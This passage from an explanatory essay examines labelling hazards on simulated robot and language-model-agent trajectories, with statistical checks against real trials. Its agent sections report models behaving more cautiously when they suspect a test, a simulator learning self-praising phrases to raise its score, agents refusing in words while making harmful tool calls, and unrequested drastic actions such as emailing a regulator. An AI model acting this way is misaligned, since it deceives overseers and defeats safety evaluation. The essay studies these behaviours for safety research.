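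Selecting only the conditions does not cause this error. If the engineer makes the dock wet more often but leaves the slip to chance, the robot still falls on 10% of the wet drives, and the cost model can learn the correct rate. StressDream selects the outcome, and its search does not provide the factor needed to correct the error.

This matters less if the cost model judges single images, because a picture of spilled coffee shows a spill however rarely spills happen. If the label applies to the whole trajectory, the cost model may learn that an ordinary way of putting down a bag is dangerous because the search kept finding the rare case where it causes an accident. A designer can avoid this by using steered clips to teach the cost model to recognise accidents, and unsteered clips to estimate how often each action leads to one.

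### Continuing a real near miss

Rare clips can also come from real situations that somebody stopped in time. If a worker presses the emergency button as the dock robot rolls towards the ledge, a simulator can continue from the last recorded moment and show what would have happened next.

The self-driving car company Waymo did this on a large scale. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them driven in 2019 with a trained operator who could take the wheel. After each takeover, Waymo gave its driving software the recorded position, speed and sensor data, and simulated what the car would have done without the operator. It then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with anyone else's recorded path.

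An overlap did not prove that there would have been a collision, because other people might have reacted differently. In an example from Schwall and colleagues, a car starts to slow for a pedestrian, but the operator takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind never needed to brake, so a simple replay would show that driver hitting the slower simulated car. In such cases Waymo replaced the recorded path with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision.

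Fewer than 0.1% of takeovers led to simulated contact, but these supplied 29 of the study's 47 contacts. The other 18 actually happened. Two of the 29 also happened, but the simulation predicted they would have been worse without the operator. Simulation also supplied five of the eight most serious events, those severe enough to set off an airbag. In one of the five, a car was driving on the wrong side of the road at night. The simulated Waymo car braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour.

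Waymo used these events to measure and improve its software, not to collect labels for a reward model. But they would suit a labelling project, because only the last few seconds are imagined and the model's errors have little time to add up. The near misses also occurred at their natural frequency, so nobody has to reweight them. If the simulations are right, the 47 contacts correspond to about one per 130,000 miles.

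Schwall and colleagues call the simulations "informative, but not definitive". Their model of other road users is simplified to give one fixed response to each situation, but a real driver might be distracted at the critical moment. Some of the 29 contacts might never have happened, and some harmless takeovers might have ended in a crash. The method also cannot supply events rarer than the near misses. There were no contacts in the two most severe categories, but if the true rate were one per 6 million miles, the chance of seeing none in 6.1 million miles would be about 36%.

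Near misses also require a real robot to get close to the danger and a person to notice in time. If the simulator has the wrong friction for wet steel, the labeller will mistake a real near miss for a false alarm.

### Hazards that no search can reach

Every steering method depends on what the model can generate. Exponential tilting multiplies each scenario's probability, so a scenario with zero probability stays at zero however large β is. Seo and colleagues met this limit when they steered a driving model towards a crash although it had never trained on collisions. In one example, the other car vanished from the scene. After they trained the model on recordings that included collisions, it could show the crash.

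The person or program that directs the search has to represent the hazard too. StressDream needs a sentence describing it, and red teaming with Veo, a general video model, needs someone to think of the dangerous object to add to the scene. The network of Uesato and colleagues needs an earlier failure that resembles it. If a video model can show a battery catching fire but nobody asks for one and no score responds to smoke, the fire will appear only as often as it does in random clips.

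Random clips therefore remain useful, because they can show a hazard that nobody has thought of yet. For estimating risk, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random and targeted sampling side by side, which takes at most twice as much sampling as the random method alone. A labelling project could likewise split its clips between random and targeted ones. If the model lacks the hazard, neither set will contain it, and the first record will have to come from a real robot, ideally one that somebody stopped before it caused harm.

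## Does this work for language-model agents?

Language-model agents act through software instead of motors. An agent reads a request, writes a *tool call*, such as a command to delete a file or send a payment, reads the tool's reply and decides what to do next. The record of these steps is its trajectory, which researchers usually call a transcript. To get a hypothetical transcript, developers connect the agent to fake tools. The agent might try to delete a folder that never existed, read that the deletion succeeded and carry on. A labeller can then mark the deletion as unsafe.

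Test environments for agents produce tool replies in different ways. The sandbox in *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) returns a made-up reply in the right format, and the run continues as if every call had succeeded. This is enough to test whether an agent is willing to do harm. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes fake tools that update a record in memory, so a program tracks what each call has changed. The sandbox in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) selects from prepared data based on the agent's request.

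A language model can instead make up the replies to an agent's tool calls, which makes it the software equivalent of a world model. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) includes a prompt for this. The model first checks that the call is well formed, that the tool exists and that no required detail is missing. It returns an error message if any check fails and invents a realistic result otherwise. The prompt also has the model score how well the call serves the user's intent. Because the same model produces both the simulated result and the label, a single misunderstanding can make both wrong.

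### ToolEmu

Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, an early emulator of this kind, in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023). GPT-4 wrote each tool's replies, given a description of the tool and the transcript so far. A second version also set up situations in which a careless agent would cause harm. GPT-4 also served as the automatic labeller, reading the finished transcript and rating how risky the agent's actions were.

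Human annotators checked whether the emulated replies could have come from real tools and whether the agent had done something risky. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were confirmed as real-world risks. If developers used 100 of these failures as unsafe examples for a cost model, about 31 would be mislabelled. The figure also doesn't account for failures that the emulator or the automatic labeller missed.

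The automatic labeller agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.48 in both cases. Cohen's kappa uses the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, and 0.48 is only moderate agreement, even though the text was clear. People can see in a transcript exactly which account the agent paid and still disagree about whether it should have checked the number first.

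Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of ToolEmu's cases. Li and colleagues compare this with OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark that runs real tools in isolated containers. Agents behaved unsafely there in 50% to 86% of the tasks that gave them an opportunity. Li and colleagues conclude that less realistic tests make agents look safer. This may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the tasks differ and the 23.9% is for the safest agent alone.

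A developer can copy a file system into a container and let an agent delete the copy, which isn't possible with a physical site such as a robot's loading dock. Emulation is most useful for systems that developers can't copy, such as a bank's payment network or another company's private software.

### When the reply is right and the consequence is wrong

An emulator can invent permissions, data or side effects that the real software lacks, or leave out real ones. Suppose an agent asks to delete a customer's record and the emulator reports that the deletion succeeded. If the real system would have refused because the agent isn't an administrator, the labeller marks a hazard that doesn't exist. If the real system would also have deleted the customer's unpaid invoices, the labeller misses most of the damage. A robot simulator has the same flaw as in the second case if it leaves out the effect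 of wet steel on braking.

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) used *EnvSimBench*, a benchmark of 400 tool calls from 167 software systems, to measure how often this happens. For each call, they gave seven language models the system's stored data, the call and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data. They then compared the predictions with the results of running the code.

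The models were right about the data at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but when a call changed something, they got the new data completely right in 10% to 23% of cases. Accuracy was between 36% and 72% for calls that made one change and no more than 4% for calls that made five.

The replies were much more accurate than the predicted data. Liu and colleagues looked at calls with three or more changes where the predicted data was wrong. For four of the models, the reply still matched the real one exactly in 50% to 64% of these cases, so a labeller who reads only the transcript would have no reason to suspect an error.

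These figures somewhat overstate the problem because a single wrong detail counts as a complete failure, and some details, such as the exact time of execution, are impossible to predict. The main test also ran the models without step-by-step reasoning. But the models were given the tool's code and the exact data, while an improvising emulator often has neither. An emulator simulating an invented company has no real database to match, so its outputs only need to be plausible and consistent. If the labels are meant to protect a particular company's database, however, the emulator has to predict correctly how that database would respond.

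Training improves models' simulations a little. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models to simulate seven kinds of software environment, using more than 10 million recorded interactions. An automatic judge compared their predictions with the environments' real replies, and the larger model scored 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. Factual accuracy scored lowest of the five qualities judged.

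During training, the simulator also learned to add self-praise to its replies, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", because this raised its score even though it didn't make the simulation more accurate. The Qwen Team countered this partly with programs that check answers strictly. Such phrases would badly mislead a labeller, because they indicate success whether or not the real call would have succeeded.

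The same simulator makes rare conditions easy to create. In one example, a short instruction gives the imaginary computer only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, so an installation fails halfway through. A safety tester could use this to see whether the agent deletes somebody's files to make room.

### Reading the actions and not the apology

A language-model agent can refuse a request in words and carry it out anyway, which creates a new way to mislabel a transcript. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models harmful workplace requests, such as filtering out female job applicants, and 21 ordinary tools with simulated replies. In 8.57% of the cases where a model made a substantive tool call, it made a harmful call and also refused or raised an ethical objection. A labeller who reads only the agent's final message could mark these transcripts as safe.

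An automatic labeller judged the text and the calls together. It agreed with one of the authors on whether the behaviour was harmful in 89% of 83 cases. It was less reliable at spotting this contradiction, and only two-thirds of the cases it flagged matched the author's labels. Bonás and colleagues also replayed the stored calls in a simulated organisation with invented employees, files and records, to see what the calls would change. A labeller could use such a replay to check the altered records as well as the conversation.

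### Can an agent tell that the world is fake?

Unlike a robot's physics, a language-model agent's behaviour may depend on whether the agent detects the simulation. If it detects that its tools are fake, it may behave better than it would in real use. Several recent projects therefore test whether simulated transcripts resemble real ones.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied Petri, an auditing tool in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and writes the tools' replies while another model acts as the agent. They showed the agent's model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit about half the time, but the four models they tested chose it much less often.

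They then let the auditor draft four versions of each message or tool reply. The agent's model criticised the drafts, the auditor revised them twice, and the agent's model chose the most realistic result.

| Agent's model | Audit chosen as more realistic, ordinary Petri | After criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
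| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

For coding tasks, another technique was to run the agent inside real coding software, so that its instructions and tool descriptions matched normal use. This raised Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but the other models stayed at 3% or below. Combining the two techniques worked better than using either alone.

Greater realism changed which failures appeared. Sonnet 4.6 refused obviously harmful requests in blunt audits, but in realistic ones it more often went along with harm that was part of routine work. GPT-5.5 failed less often in realistic audits, because many of its failures in ordinary audits were drastic actions that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits no longer provoked them. An unrealistic emulator can therefore hide some failures and produce others that would be rare in practice. Making the audits more realistic also caused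 them to drift away from the situations they were meant to test.

Another approach is to start from a real trajectory. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cut recorded coding sessions partway through and had a model write up to three more exchanges that contained a temptation. In one scenario, the agent's own login fails while it tries to submit code, and a colleague's valid login is in a nearby file. Only the end of the trajectory is imaginary, as in Waymo's simulations of what would have happened without the operator.

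An automatic judge compared these continuations with other real sessions and rated them more realistic 42% of the time. The original sessions scored 43%, and audits that Lim and Neo built from scratch scored 29%. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the comparison used only ten original sessions. The method also needs real sessions into which the hazard would fit naturally; a recording of someone fixing a website, for example, is a poor start for a scenario about a hospital's drug orders.

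In 900 continuations, no agent stated outright that it was in a test, and only five transcripts suggested that the agent might suspect one. In one, Kimi K3 wondered whether a locked file was a "test/sandbox mechanism". Agents can suspect a test without writing it down, so Ahlqvist and colleagues treat such remarks as a lower limit on how often agents are suspicious. They cite earlier audits in which some models voiced suspicion 17% to 21% of the time. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

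If an agent is more careful when it suspects its tools are simulated, its transcripts understate how often it would cause harm in real use. The individual labels can still be correct, because sending money to the wrong account is unsafe whichever agent does it. Developers could therefore train a cost model on transcripts from a less suspicious or deliberately careless agent. Those transcripts would not include failures that only a more capable agent commits, and only when it believes its tools are real.

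### Predicting the consequences of a call

Developers can also put a learned safety check between the agent and its tools. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that reads the task, the transcript so far and the agent's proposed call, then allows, holds or blocks the call before it runs. A frozen language model turns the text into lists of numbers, and a small network keeps a running summary of the transcript and predicts how the proposed call would change that summary. DreamGuard uses this prediction to estimate whether the call is hazardous in itself and whether the transcript is heading towards a hazard.

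To train and test this, the researchers needed to know where each unsafe transcript went wrong. They chose the earliest action that would cause a concrete hazardous outcome or transition if executed. An action that only looks sensitive doesn't count. Suppose an agent finds a confidential file, moves it to a shared workspace and then creates a public link to it. The hazard begins with the link, as long as moving the file to the workspace didn't expose it to anyone new.

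Where a dataset had no reliable labels for individual steps, GPT-5.1 proposed labels and two people reviewed them independently. Across three datasets, the reviewers chose the same step in 80% to 88% of cases and came within one step of each other in 90% to 95%. A final decision settled each disagreement. The reviewers may have agreed more often because they worked from the same proposed labels. These labels were used only for testing, because the training set, SafetyDrift, already had its own.

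The check learns to recognise approaching danger from a target for each step t before the hazardous step h:

target = exp(−(h − t − 1) / 1.5)

This applies to the three steps before the hazard, and earlier steps get 0. If the agent creates the public link at step 5, the targets for steps 2, 3 and 4 are 0.26, 0.51 and 1. Moving the file at step 4 therefore gets the same approaching-danger target as publishing it. This gives DreamGuard a chance to act early, but may also teach it to interrupt people who are only tidying their folders. The move's target for the separate immediate-hazard score is still 0.

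The researchers trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on SafetyDrift, then applied it unchanged to the other three datasets.

| Dataset | Unsafe transcripts it interrupted | Safe transcripts it interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

DreamGuard's results on SafetyDrift are impressive. It stepped in before the hazard in 96.3% of unsafe transcripts, by an average of 3.6 steps. However, the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe transcripts. The average is also earlier than the three steps with a raised target, so DreamGuard may be reacting partly to the type of task instead of to growing danger. On the other datasets, it misses about a quarter of the unsafe transcripts.

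In a live test with simulated tools, an agent running on GPT-5.1 had a safe outcome in 9 of 48 unsafe cases without protection and 35 of 48 with DreamGuard. It completed 47 of 52 harmless tasks with DreamGuard, down from 49 without it. The check took about 25 milliseconds per call, so an agent could use it before every action.

Predicting the consequence did help. When Lin and colleagues removed this step and scored the situation before the call, false alarms on ASSE-Security rose from 9.8% to 25.4%. But the prediction is a list of numbers, so people can't read it and check whether the software would behave that way. They label recorded transcripts instead, and the network has to generalise from those labels to its own predictions.

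### Labels with no people at all

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses only automatic labellers. It monitors tool-free conversations in which a user gradually persuades a language model to produce harmful content. Three classifiers assess each of the model's responses, and the label is the fraction of classifiers that flag it as harmful. The attack counts as successful once at least two classifiers flag the same response.

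When the signs of an attack are ambiguous, SafeDream predicts sixteen possible futures for the conversation, each three turns long. Eight use user messages from known attacks, and eight use messages from ordinary conversations. If the attack futures look much more dangerous than the ordinary ones, SafeDream raises an alarm. These futures are also lists of numbers, not readable text.

A risk score trained only on real conversations may be inaccurate on imagined ones, because they contain the world model's prediction errors. Yan and colleagues therefore train the score on imagined futures too. They push it towards 1 for attack futures and towards 0 for ordinary ones, with an extra penalty if the two scores are less than 0.3 apart. Each future is labelled by where its user messages came from, and no classifier checks its content. The attack messages include the harmless openings of attacks,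 so some futures with a target of 1 may contain nothing harmful.

On the main benchmark, SafeDream flagged attacks an average of 1.11 turns before the model complied, and falsely flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations. Without imagined futures, the lead fell to 0.53 turns. When SafeDream imagined only attacks, with no ordinary futures for comparison, the false alarm rate rose to 25.6%.

The same three classifiers labelled the training data and decided which test conversations were harmful, so the results show that SafeDream can predict the classifiers' labels, which may differ from a person's. If each classifier misses 10% of harmful responses independently, a majority vote misses fewer than 3%, but if they all miss the same ones, it still misses 10%. Each classifier also classified one response at a time, without the rest of the conversation. If a user collects a dangerous recipe one harmless-looking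 ingredient at a time, all three may label every response as safe.

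## How can labels on imagined behaviour be checked against reality?

SafeDream's test relied on the same classifiers as its training labels. Developers would make a similar mistake if they tested a dock robot only inside the world model that produced its training clips. If that model doesn't simulate wet steel, neither the labels nor the test will cover it. Wang and colleagues write that the value of a simulated evaluation depends on how independent it is of the system it evaluates and how well it covers the conditions of use. Someone eventually has to compare the predictions with a *reference execution*, a run in the real world or in a trusted simulator.

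### Predicted and real outcomes

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025), the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind compared people's labels on simulated robot behaviour with the results of real trials. The team tested eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, in more than 1,600 real trials. In simulation, the policy acted on generated video for eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded. The simulated success rates gave an accurate ranking of the eight versions and rose and fell with the real rates, but they were too low.

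The team then edited the starting images to add coloured cloths, soft toys or unfamiliar objects, and built matching scenes on real tables. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

The red teaming is the part most relevant to safety labels. An AI model generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, and the video model predicted what the policy would do. In one video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt such scenes with props, and the real robot did the same unsafe things.

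This is good evidence that a video model can reveal real dangers. But checking only the flagged cases exposes false alarms, not missed hazards, as with automatic labellers. The examples also don't give a failure rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes the same point about counterexamples in software testing.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared individual outcomes on a larger scale in *GigaWorld-1*. Their benchmark contains 2,989 real trajectories from eight tasks. They sampled 324,000 short generated segments from the entries of more than 100 teams in a public competition. These segments join into roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete episodes. People scored each episode on whether it ended the same way as the real run and whether the video looked right. One of the four possible scores covers the worst case for a labeller, a stable, convincing video with the wrong ending.

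Some common measures of video quality were misleading. Background stability correlated negatively with the human scores (−0.45), because a model that ignores the robot's actions and generates a still picture scores perfectly on it. An AI model's rating of physical contact also had a slightly negative correlation. Developers therefore can't use either measure as a substitute for real outcomes.

Ma and colleagues also built a world model, GigaWorld-1. Its predicted success rates were closer to the real ones than those of the competition models, which often overestimated success. The advertised 14.9% improvement is an average over six measures of video quality, not an improvement in predicting success rates. Ma and colleagues list optimism about failures that depend on contact as an unsolved problem, and say their tasks do not fully cover safety-critical uses.

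### Why a correct ranking is not enough

World models can now rank policies very well. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success for six policies, each with 90 matched sessions. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), predictions can be useful for ranking even when the predicted rates don't match the real ones. A ranking helps a developer choose which policy to improve, but deciding whether a policy is safe enough requires its actual failure rate.

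Suppose three dock robots actually fall on 1%, 2% and 4% of trips, and the model predicts 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%. The ranking is right and the correlation is exactly 1, but every prediction is ten times too low. If the limit is one fall per 200 trips (0.5%), the model would pass all three robots even though their real fall rates exceed it.

Researchers also use mean maximum rank violation, where 0 is perfect. When the model ranks two policies in the wrong order, the penalty is the difference between their real success rates. This works for ordinary tasks, since confusing two nearly equal policies does little harm. But a robot that falls once in 1,000 trips and one that falls once in 100 have success rates of 99.9% and 99%. If the model ranks the more dangerous robot higher, the penalty is only 0.009.

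Even a correct failure rate can hide wrong labels. If 10 of 100 trajectories really end in a fall, and the model shows falls in 10 different ones, its failure rate is correct but it mislabels every real fall. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a milder case of errors cancelling out. Across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty, its world model overestimated success by 0.42 percentage points on average compared with a physics simulator, but the typical error in a single combination was 7.08 points. The model it improved on had a typical error of 12.92 points and tended to show successes after failed grasps.

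For safety labels, the more relevant figure is therefore the share of trajectories unsafe in reality that are labelled safe. The survey *Physical AI* notes that a simulated evaluation can wrongly accept or reject a policy because of errors in the model or in the judge. To tell these errors apart, developers can execute a trajectory, then have one group of people label the real footage and another label the model's version.

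Some models overestimate how often a robot will succeed, while others underestimate it. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both of the models it compared made tasks easier than they really were, and *ProWorld* (2026) warns that imaginary interactions can conceal real failures. The Veo model underestimated success, but this can also hide unsafe behaviour. If the imagined gripper keeps failing to pick up a knife, the simulation won't show what the robot would do while holding it.

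A simulator that matches real robots in the setup researchers tested may not match them in another. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models ranked two policies in the reverse of their real order when generating video in two refinement steps, a setting that saves computing time. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* notes that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits an error in the simulator.

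### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

If a simulator is consistently wrong, a small number of real trials can measure the error and remove it from the simulated result. Badithela and colleagues do this with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. They run n situations both in reality and in simulation, and N more in simulation only. The estimate is

μ̂ = (1/N) × Σ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) × Σ [Yᵢ − f(xᵢ)]

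where f(x) is the simulated outcome in situation x and Y is the real one. The first term is the simulated average. The second is the average difference between real and simulated outcomes in the paired trials, and it corrects the simulator's bias.

Suppose we want to know how often the dock robot comes within 10 centimetres of the ledge. In 10,000 simulated drives it does so 400 times, or 4%. We also run 200 drives both ways, with these results:

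| | Real near miss | No real near miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated near miss** | 6 | 2 |
| **No simulated near miss** | 10 | 182 |

The real robot had 16 near misses and the simulated one had 8, so the average difference is 8/200, or 4 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 4% + 4% = 8%, twice what the simulator predicted.

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the 200 paired drives. The differences have a variance of about 0.058 and the simulated outcomes have one of about 0.038, so the standard error is

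√(0.058/200 + 0.038/10,000) ≈ 0.017

and an approximate 95% interval runs from 4.6% to 11.4%. The 200 real drives alone would have given 4.2% to 11.8%. The simulation has narrowed the interval by about a tenth, which is worth roughly 50 extra real drives.

The gain in the real experiments was similar. Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm on about 120 objects, using a stricter method that gives valid intervals even for small samples. For one policy, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Combining paired results on 60 objects with simulated results on 700 more reduced the average interval width from 0.187 to 0.16 and saved more than a quarter of the real trials. For another policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. In a third test, the correlation was about zero and simulation saved no real trials.

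Adding simulated trials can't narrow the interval indefinitely. Even with a million simulated drives, the estimate in the example above would still have the uncertainty that comes from using only 200 paired differences.

### When the hazard never happens

The correction works for near misses because they are common enough to appear in the real trials, but actual falls may be too rare. Suppose the simulator predicts 10 falls in 10,000 drives, and the 200 paired drives contain no falls in either version. All the differences are zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.1%. The simple formula for the standard error then gives an interval of roughly 0.04% to 0.16%. This apparent precision depends on the simulator being right about falls, which the paired drives could not test because they contained none.

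The real drives support a much weaker conclusion. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no falls in n independent drives is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n

so with 95% confidence the rate is below about 3/n. For 200 drives without a fall, that is 1.5%, fifteen times what the simulator predicted. To show that the robot falls less than once in 1,000 trips, developers need about 3,000 real trips without a fall. For once in 10,000, they need 30,000.

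A valid interval for the corrected estimate has to stay wide for the same reason. We would expect to see zero falls in both versions if the simulator were accurate, but also if it had the wrong friction and showed only a tenth of the real falls. Importance sampling makes the simulated estimate more precise but does not help distinguish these two cases.

Developers can learn more from each real trial by measuring a quantity that varies from trial to trial. A drive that ends without a fall still has a stopping distance, and 200 stopping distances can show whether the simulated robot brakes better than the real one. Estimating a fall rate from stopping distances requires an assumption about how the two are related, but people can at least state and examine that assumption.

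### Do the training data support the prediction?

Some predictions deserve suspicion before anyone runs a trial, because the training data contain almost nothing like them. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, turn this into a test. For each action, they calculate a weight:

α = (how often the planner picks the action) / (how often it appears in the data)

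They then compare the planner with a rule that always takes some fixed action b:

certificate = predicted gain over b − (model error) × (distance between the two sets of weights)

If the certificate is clearly negative for some b, the data don't support the planner's choice.

Suppose people drove slowly past the ledge in 99.5% of recordings and fast in 0.5%. A planner that always drives fast has a weight of 200 on that action, and its distance from "always drive slowly" is about 14. Multiplying that distance by a model error of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.7. If the model predicts a gain of 0.3, the planner fails because the gain is smaller than the penalty. If a quarter of the recordings had been fast, the distance would be about 2.3 and the penalty 0.12, so the planner would pass.

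Kim and colleagues measured *regret*, the value lost by not choosing the best available action, on a scale where the best action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. In a simulated task where a robot pushes blocks, 22% of decisions passed the test. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When the researchers instead trusted the 22% of decisions with the best video quality by a standard pixel measure, those decisions had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

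A model's own uncertainty won't always reveal its errors, because a model that wrongly predicts normal braking on wet steel every time will look certain. Kim and colleagues compared different ways of collecting 300 new clips. Choosing the situations where the model was most uncertain left regret at 0.38, no better than collecting more of the same data. Choosing situations that the data didn't cover reduced it to 0.30.

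Uncertainty estimates can also be right for one policy and wrong for another. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, calculated error margins for a released robot world model that should contain the real outcome 90% of the time. They calibrated these margins on recordings weighted towards small arm movements. When they shifted the weight towards large movements, the margins contained the real outcome only 55% of the time, although neither the model nor the robot had changed. Reweighting the calibration data to match the new movements raised this to about 91%. The test was small, with 192 recorded transitions, and reweighting works only for movements that appear in the recordings at least occasionally.

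A dock robot that trains on careful human driving and then plans faster routes would have this problem. Its margins would be too narrow on the drives where wide margins matter most.

Checks of data support can still miss important differences, because they compare situations as the model represents them. If wet and dry steel look the same on camera, thousands of drives on dry steel will appear to support a prediction about a drive on wet steel. Kim and colleagues also measured average regret rather than accidents, and even the best available action can be unsafe.

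### Evidence from a robot that is already safe

If an older, safe policy is already running on the dock, its ordinary trips can provide evidence about a new policy. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes such a test, called Dejavu. It reweights the costs recorded on the old policy's real trips by how much more or less often the new policy would have taken the same actions. Developers deploy the new policy only if an upper bound on its expected cost is below the limit.

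The quality of the simulator that trained the new policy doesn't affect this guarantee. A bad simulator produces candidate policies that need more real data to pass the test, or that never pass. The guarantee also covers an unlimited series of updates. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of the total allowed chance of error, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, and these fractions never add up to more than 1.

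The method suits new policies that differ only slightly from the old one. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 50 recorded actions, the weight on that trip is 1.1⁵⁰, about 117, and a few such trips can dominate the result. If the old policy never drives along the ledge, its trips contain no evidence about driving there.

The test also needs the true cost of each real trip. A fall is easy to record, but if the costs come from a cost model trained on imagined clips, the test will miss any hazard that the model fails to detect.

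### Soft barriers, cheap objects and low speeds

Developers can also produce real evidence in ways that limit the damage. Examples include the foam barriers and plastic cups mentioned earlier, and the cups that CureWM's robot arm dropped. Similarly, most of the 120 objects that Badithela and colleagues used were toy kitchen items.

Low speeds are especially useful for checking a simulator. On a level floor, a robot that locks its wheels stops after a distance of

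d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. Suppose the simulator assumes μ = 0.4 for wet steel and the real value is 0.2. At half a metre per second, the simulated robot stops in 3.2 centimetres and the real one in 6.4. Anyone with a tape measure can find that error on a wet plate in the middle of the floor, far from the ledge. At two metres per second, the same error is the difference between 51 centimetres and 102, which could easily put the robot over the edge.

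The calculation assumes that friction stays the same at higher speeds, but a film of water may lower it. The load may also shift, or the camera image may blur. The world models in WorldFailBench tended to miss such abrupt changes, so the slow test and the simulator could agree and both be wrong about the fast drive.

Soft barriers and props change the scene as well as the consequences. A foam wall in front of a ledge hides the ledge, so the test may show only that the robot avoids foam. A rubber hand can show whether the gripper goes where a hand might be, but unlike a real hand, it can't flinch or reach for the block at the same moment. The Gemini Robotics Team accepts that props are "not fully representative" and recommends large-scale simulation and careful, small-scale tests on hardware. Statistical corrections don't remove this limitation, so developers who estimate a failure rate with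 toy tomatoes need a separate argument that it also holds for glass jars.

### The accidents that remain

Checking the agent can cause accidents too. Suppose the limit is one fall per 1,000 trips and the robot actually falls once in 2,000. The robot meets the limit, but showing this takes 3,000 trips without a fall. It will fall 1.5 times on average in that many trips, and it has only a 22% chance of completing them without falling. If it falls once, the developers need about 4,700 trips in total to show the same thing. To have a 90% chance of passing the 3,000-trip test, the robot would have to fall no more than about once in 28,000 trips.

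A full count of real unsafe events includes those in the world model's training data, in any trial runs used to choose settings (Rahtz and colleagues used such runs), and in the final check. The total can still be far lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning, which led to more than 900 falls in their arena. A person with an emergency button can turn many of the remaining falls into near misses.

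Some hazards, such as a gripper crushing someone's hand, are unacceptable even once, so nobody could run 3,000 trials that put a hand at risk. The argument for deployment then has to rest on simulation, tests with substitutes such as rubber hands, and physical limits that hold even if the labels are wrong, such as a motor too weak to break a finger.
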